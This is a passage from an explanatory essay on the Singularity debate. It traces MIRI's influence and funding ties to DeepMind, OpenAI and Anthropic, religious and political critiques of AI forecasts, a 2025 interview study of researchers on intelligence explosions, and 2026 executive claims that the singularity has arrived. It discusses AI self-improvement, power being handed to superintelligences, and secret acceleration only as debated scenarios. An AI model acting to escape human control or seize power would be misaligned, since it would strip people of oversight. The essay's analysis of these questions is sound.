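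Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of MIRI in May 2012, doubting that its speculative work would lead to measurable results. He later helped found Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, which gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. By July 2022, its grants to MIRI totaled more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

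The wider shift is harder to attribute. Donors who don't believe that AI will improve itself can still worry, for example, that criminals might use it to make a biological weapon. Thorstad also lists about ten organisations, from the Future of Humanity Institute to Anthropic, and says the Singularity hypothesis has influenced their discussions of existential risk. That is plausible for all of them, but the influence could range from inspiring an organisation's founding to being an argument that its staff discuss and reject.

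Some of the links to the leading AI companies are on record. In 2008 Shane Legg warned Yudkowsky that putting safety first would lose the race. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, helped match donations to the Institute that winter. He later invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

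OpenAI named Thiel among its backers when it launched in December 2015. Altman described a more direct influence in a February 2023 post, writing that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He thought Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Farrell (2025) recalls that remark at the start of *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book.

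Anthropic's link to the Institute goes back to 2011, when Dario Amodei joined a phone call in which Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the Institute's work. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. One phone call is too little evidence to judge how much the Institute's arguments influenced Amodei.

These records show that the companies' founders knew the arguments and that some of their early money came from the Institute's donors. Whether the companies would have existed without those arguments and that money is conjecture. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and the progress of neural networks after 2012 would have attracted investors anyway. Altman may also have thanked Yudkowsky partly to tease a critic. If Altman's account is roughly right, though, a campaign to make AI safe helped start the race that Yudkowsky now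 wants to stop. The campaign would also have achieved something close to Yudkowsky's plan in 2000, when he wanted industry to bring about superintelligence sooner.

Kurzweil's side also had influence. He became a director of engineering at Google in 2012, at the personal invitation of co-founder Larry Page. Becker quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who called such ideas "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many of the most influential people in technology. This is one well-placed observer's impression and is hard to connect with any particular decision.

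### Religion

Many critics think both views owe more to religion than to computer science. Kurzweil's plan to recreate his father, who died in 1970, makes this easier to argue. He has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and he expects AI to combine these with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him to produce a copy that talks like his father. To Becker, the Singularity's appeal is its promise that clever enough programming can meet every need and settle every political question.

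Becker told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that technology billionaires hold "almost a religious faith", rooted in the Christian millenarian belief in a coming age of perfection and in bad readings of science fiction. In his view, this faith excuses believers from legal and moral limits, and even from worrying about death. He calls the wider set of beliefs "the ideology of technological salvation" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). It includes the views of the effective altruists and rationalists who worry about AI, as well as those of the enthusiasts.

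Max More had made a similar complaint from inside the movement. He used the phrase "Future Rapture" for a Singularity that believers await the way some Christians wait for God to lift them to heaven.

The sociologist James Hughes made the comparison more exact in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited and Yudkowsky contributed to. Christian millennialists expect a thousand years of peace but disagree about how it will begin. Premillennialists think Christ will return suddenly, after a time of disasters, and start it himself. Postmillennialists think believers will build it gradually and Christ will return afterwards.

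The sudden and gradual versions of Christian belief about the kingdom resemble the rupture and gradual-abundance views of AI, but they differ from them on who has to act. In Christianity, the gradual version asks more of ordinary people because they have to build the kingdom, while the sudden version leaves the decisive step to God. In the dispute about AI, Yudkowsky expects a sudden break and insists that everything depends on human effort, whereas Kurzweil asks much less of people because he expects gradual change.

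Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares the plot of AI stories to religious accounts of the end, which often move from a time of trial to a crisis that threatens everyone, then to rescue by a divine power, and finally to a utopia. In stories about AI, the rescue may be a technical breakthrough or a complete change in how governments regulate technology. This pattern fits Yudkowsky's early writings well, because he expected a Friendly AI to arrive just before a war that would kill everyone. But the fit is a weak basis for conclusions, because the pattern fits a public health campaign almost as well. People who warn of a real danger also describe a threat, a remedy and a better world afterwards.

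### Power

Other critics ask who benefits from talk about superintelligence. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the people who predict it most loudly are the ones building it. By warning of a future catastrophe, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. He argues that this draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as software that controls every movement of a warehouse worker. He cites a 2023 US executive order that mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models.

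O'Sullivan's argument works best against executives who warn about AI while racing to build it. It doesn't explain MIRI, which has no product to sell and wants governments to stop the companies altogether. Duties on the developers of large models are also hard to reconcile with the idea that those developers are escaping regulation. He is right that lawmakers have limited time, but rules about present and future harms do not have to compete, and some measures, such as outside inspection of AI companies, would help with both.

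The philosopher Émile Torres includes the safety movement in the accusation. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and regards them together as a religion. In the scenario "AI 2040", Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe a good future in which people willingly hand power to virtuous superintelligences. Torres (2026) objects in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that a tiny group is choosing this future for everyone else, and that people who don't want it may resist violently.

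Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagree about how dangerous the transition is, but this criticism shows that both have hoped for a world transformed by superhuman minds, which their dispute can hide. Someone who dislikes that prospect has reason to object to both. But Torres cites no survey when he writes that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose letting superintelligence take over. People can also oppose being ruled by AI and still want much of what it might provide.

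Fisher and Severini offer a milder diagnosis, that the main disputes about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, more than factual ones about the machines. That describes the quarrel quite well as it stood in 2002, when neither side had much AI to examine. It is less true of questions on which researchers can now collect data, such as the size of *r* or the effect of a training method.

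### The reply to these readings

In his 2007 essay on the three schools, Yudkowsky complained of a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the Singularity, which he called apocalyptism. He described people who read a blog post about a newspaper article, understood none of the three theses, and concluded that some nerds expected something huge and unspecified to happen. They then dismissed it as "geek religion". He objected that this version has no premises or conclusion, so nobody can argue with it.

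Horgan later put the charge to Yudkowsky directly, calling the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from war, inequality and climate change. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to predict facts by psychoanalysing people. He argued that whether a self-improving AI sets off an intelligence explosion or fizzles depends on the algorithms, and that some people would be escapists either way. He compared Horgan's reasoning to deciding that there are no goblins in the closet because only silly people believe in goblins, when the right method is to open the closet and look.

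This is logically correct, since a belief may come from a wish for immortality and still be true. But the critics' evidence still matters, though less, because most people can't check the arguments themselves and have to decide how far to trust the people who make them. If a community selects its members for their hopes or fears about AI, agreement within it is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. That applies to both Kurzweil's admirers and Yudkowsky's, and it makes the opinions of researchers outside both groups more valuable.

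### What researchers told interviewers in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), speaking to each for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

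Seventeen participants described roughly the same path. AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the overall direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. Their forecasts diverged beyond that point. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers from the leading companies, and participants disagreed about dates and what governments should do. They were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all wanted more transparency.

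The participants' most common fears were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up in secret. Twenty participants gave a clear opinion on whether companies would release AI able to speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on the government. The usual reasons for keeping it were to stay ahead of competitors and to save scarce computing power. Those who expected a release pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors. Hanson and Shulman had disagreed about the same question in 2008.

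The 20 out of 25 result does not mean that 80% of AI researchers agree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not. Field's team found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The difference between company and university researchers could have more than one cause. Company researchers see newer models, which may make them better informed, but they also chose to work where people expect AI to become extremely powerful.

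The interviews cannot settle the dispute between the two views either. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, with exponential growth and eventually no need for people. Kurzweil could accept almost all of that. Most participants used "singularity", "takeoff", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, so the distinctions that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had drawn had largely disappeared in conversation. One company researcher defended "singularity" in Vinge's original sense, though people mock the word, because he could not see past the point at which something improves itself so quickly.

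### The Singularity declared

In 2026 the heads of three AI companies revived the word "singularity". Hassabis said in May that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk later posted that it had arrived, and Altman said the same a few weeks after him, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Hassabis's claim is the most modest, since "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead.

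All three men run companies that sell AI, and investors have good reason to back such companies if a Singularity is under way. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells them chips and profits from the same excitement, dismissed the talk as "made up". Commercial interest alone therefore does not predict what an executive will say.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, objected that none of them had defined the term. He also argued that no reasonable definition has been met, because the promised age of abundance has not come, some employers who replaced staff with AI have quietly hired people again, and humans can still switch the machines off.

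Marcus's complaint about definitions is strong, because the answer depends on what "Singularity" means. Kurzweil predicts that people will multiply their intelligence by merging with AI around 2045, which has not happened. Good's version requires machines that design better machines without human help, and people still direct AI research. If the word only means that AI has begun to speed up its own development, good evidence supports the executives, but Yudkowsky and Kurzweil would both have considered that an early stage. Marcus's own tests also measure different things. Rehired staff are evidence of how well companies use AI, but they show little about how fast it is improving.

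Bostrom suggested that people might pass the Singularity's point of no return without noticing, just as someone falling into a large black hole would. He saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current AI but thought it still could not keep learning from experience, and compared it to a brilliant new employee for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

The business press also adopted the word. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) appeared in November in a package of articles called "Welcome to the Singularity". Kurzweil told the magazine that people were already expanding who they are by putting language into machines, since it "did not come from Mars". The philosopher Susan Schneider warned that someone who replaces too much of their brain may unknowingly end their own life and leave a different person behind. If she is right, merging with machines, which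 is Kurzweil's answer to the danger of superintelligence, might not save the people who choose it.

Altman, who had predicted a gentle Singularity the year before, said he got nervous when he heard that people thought they had solved alignment well enough to continue because their model was "a nice guy". He also asked whose values an AI should be aligned to when different parts of humanity disagree.
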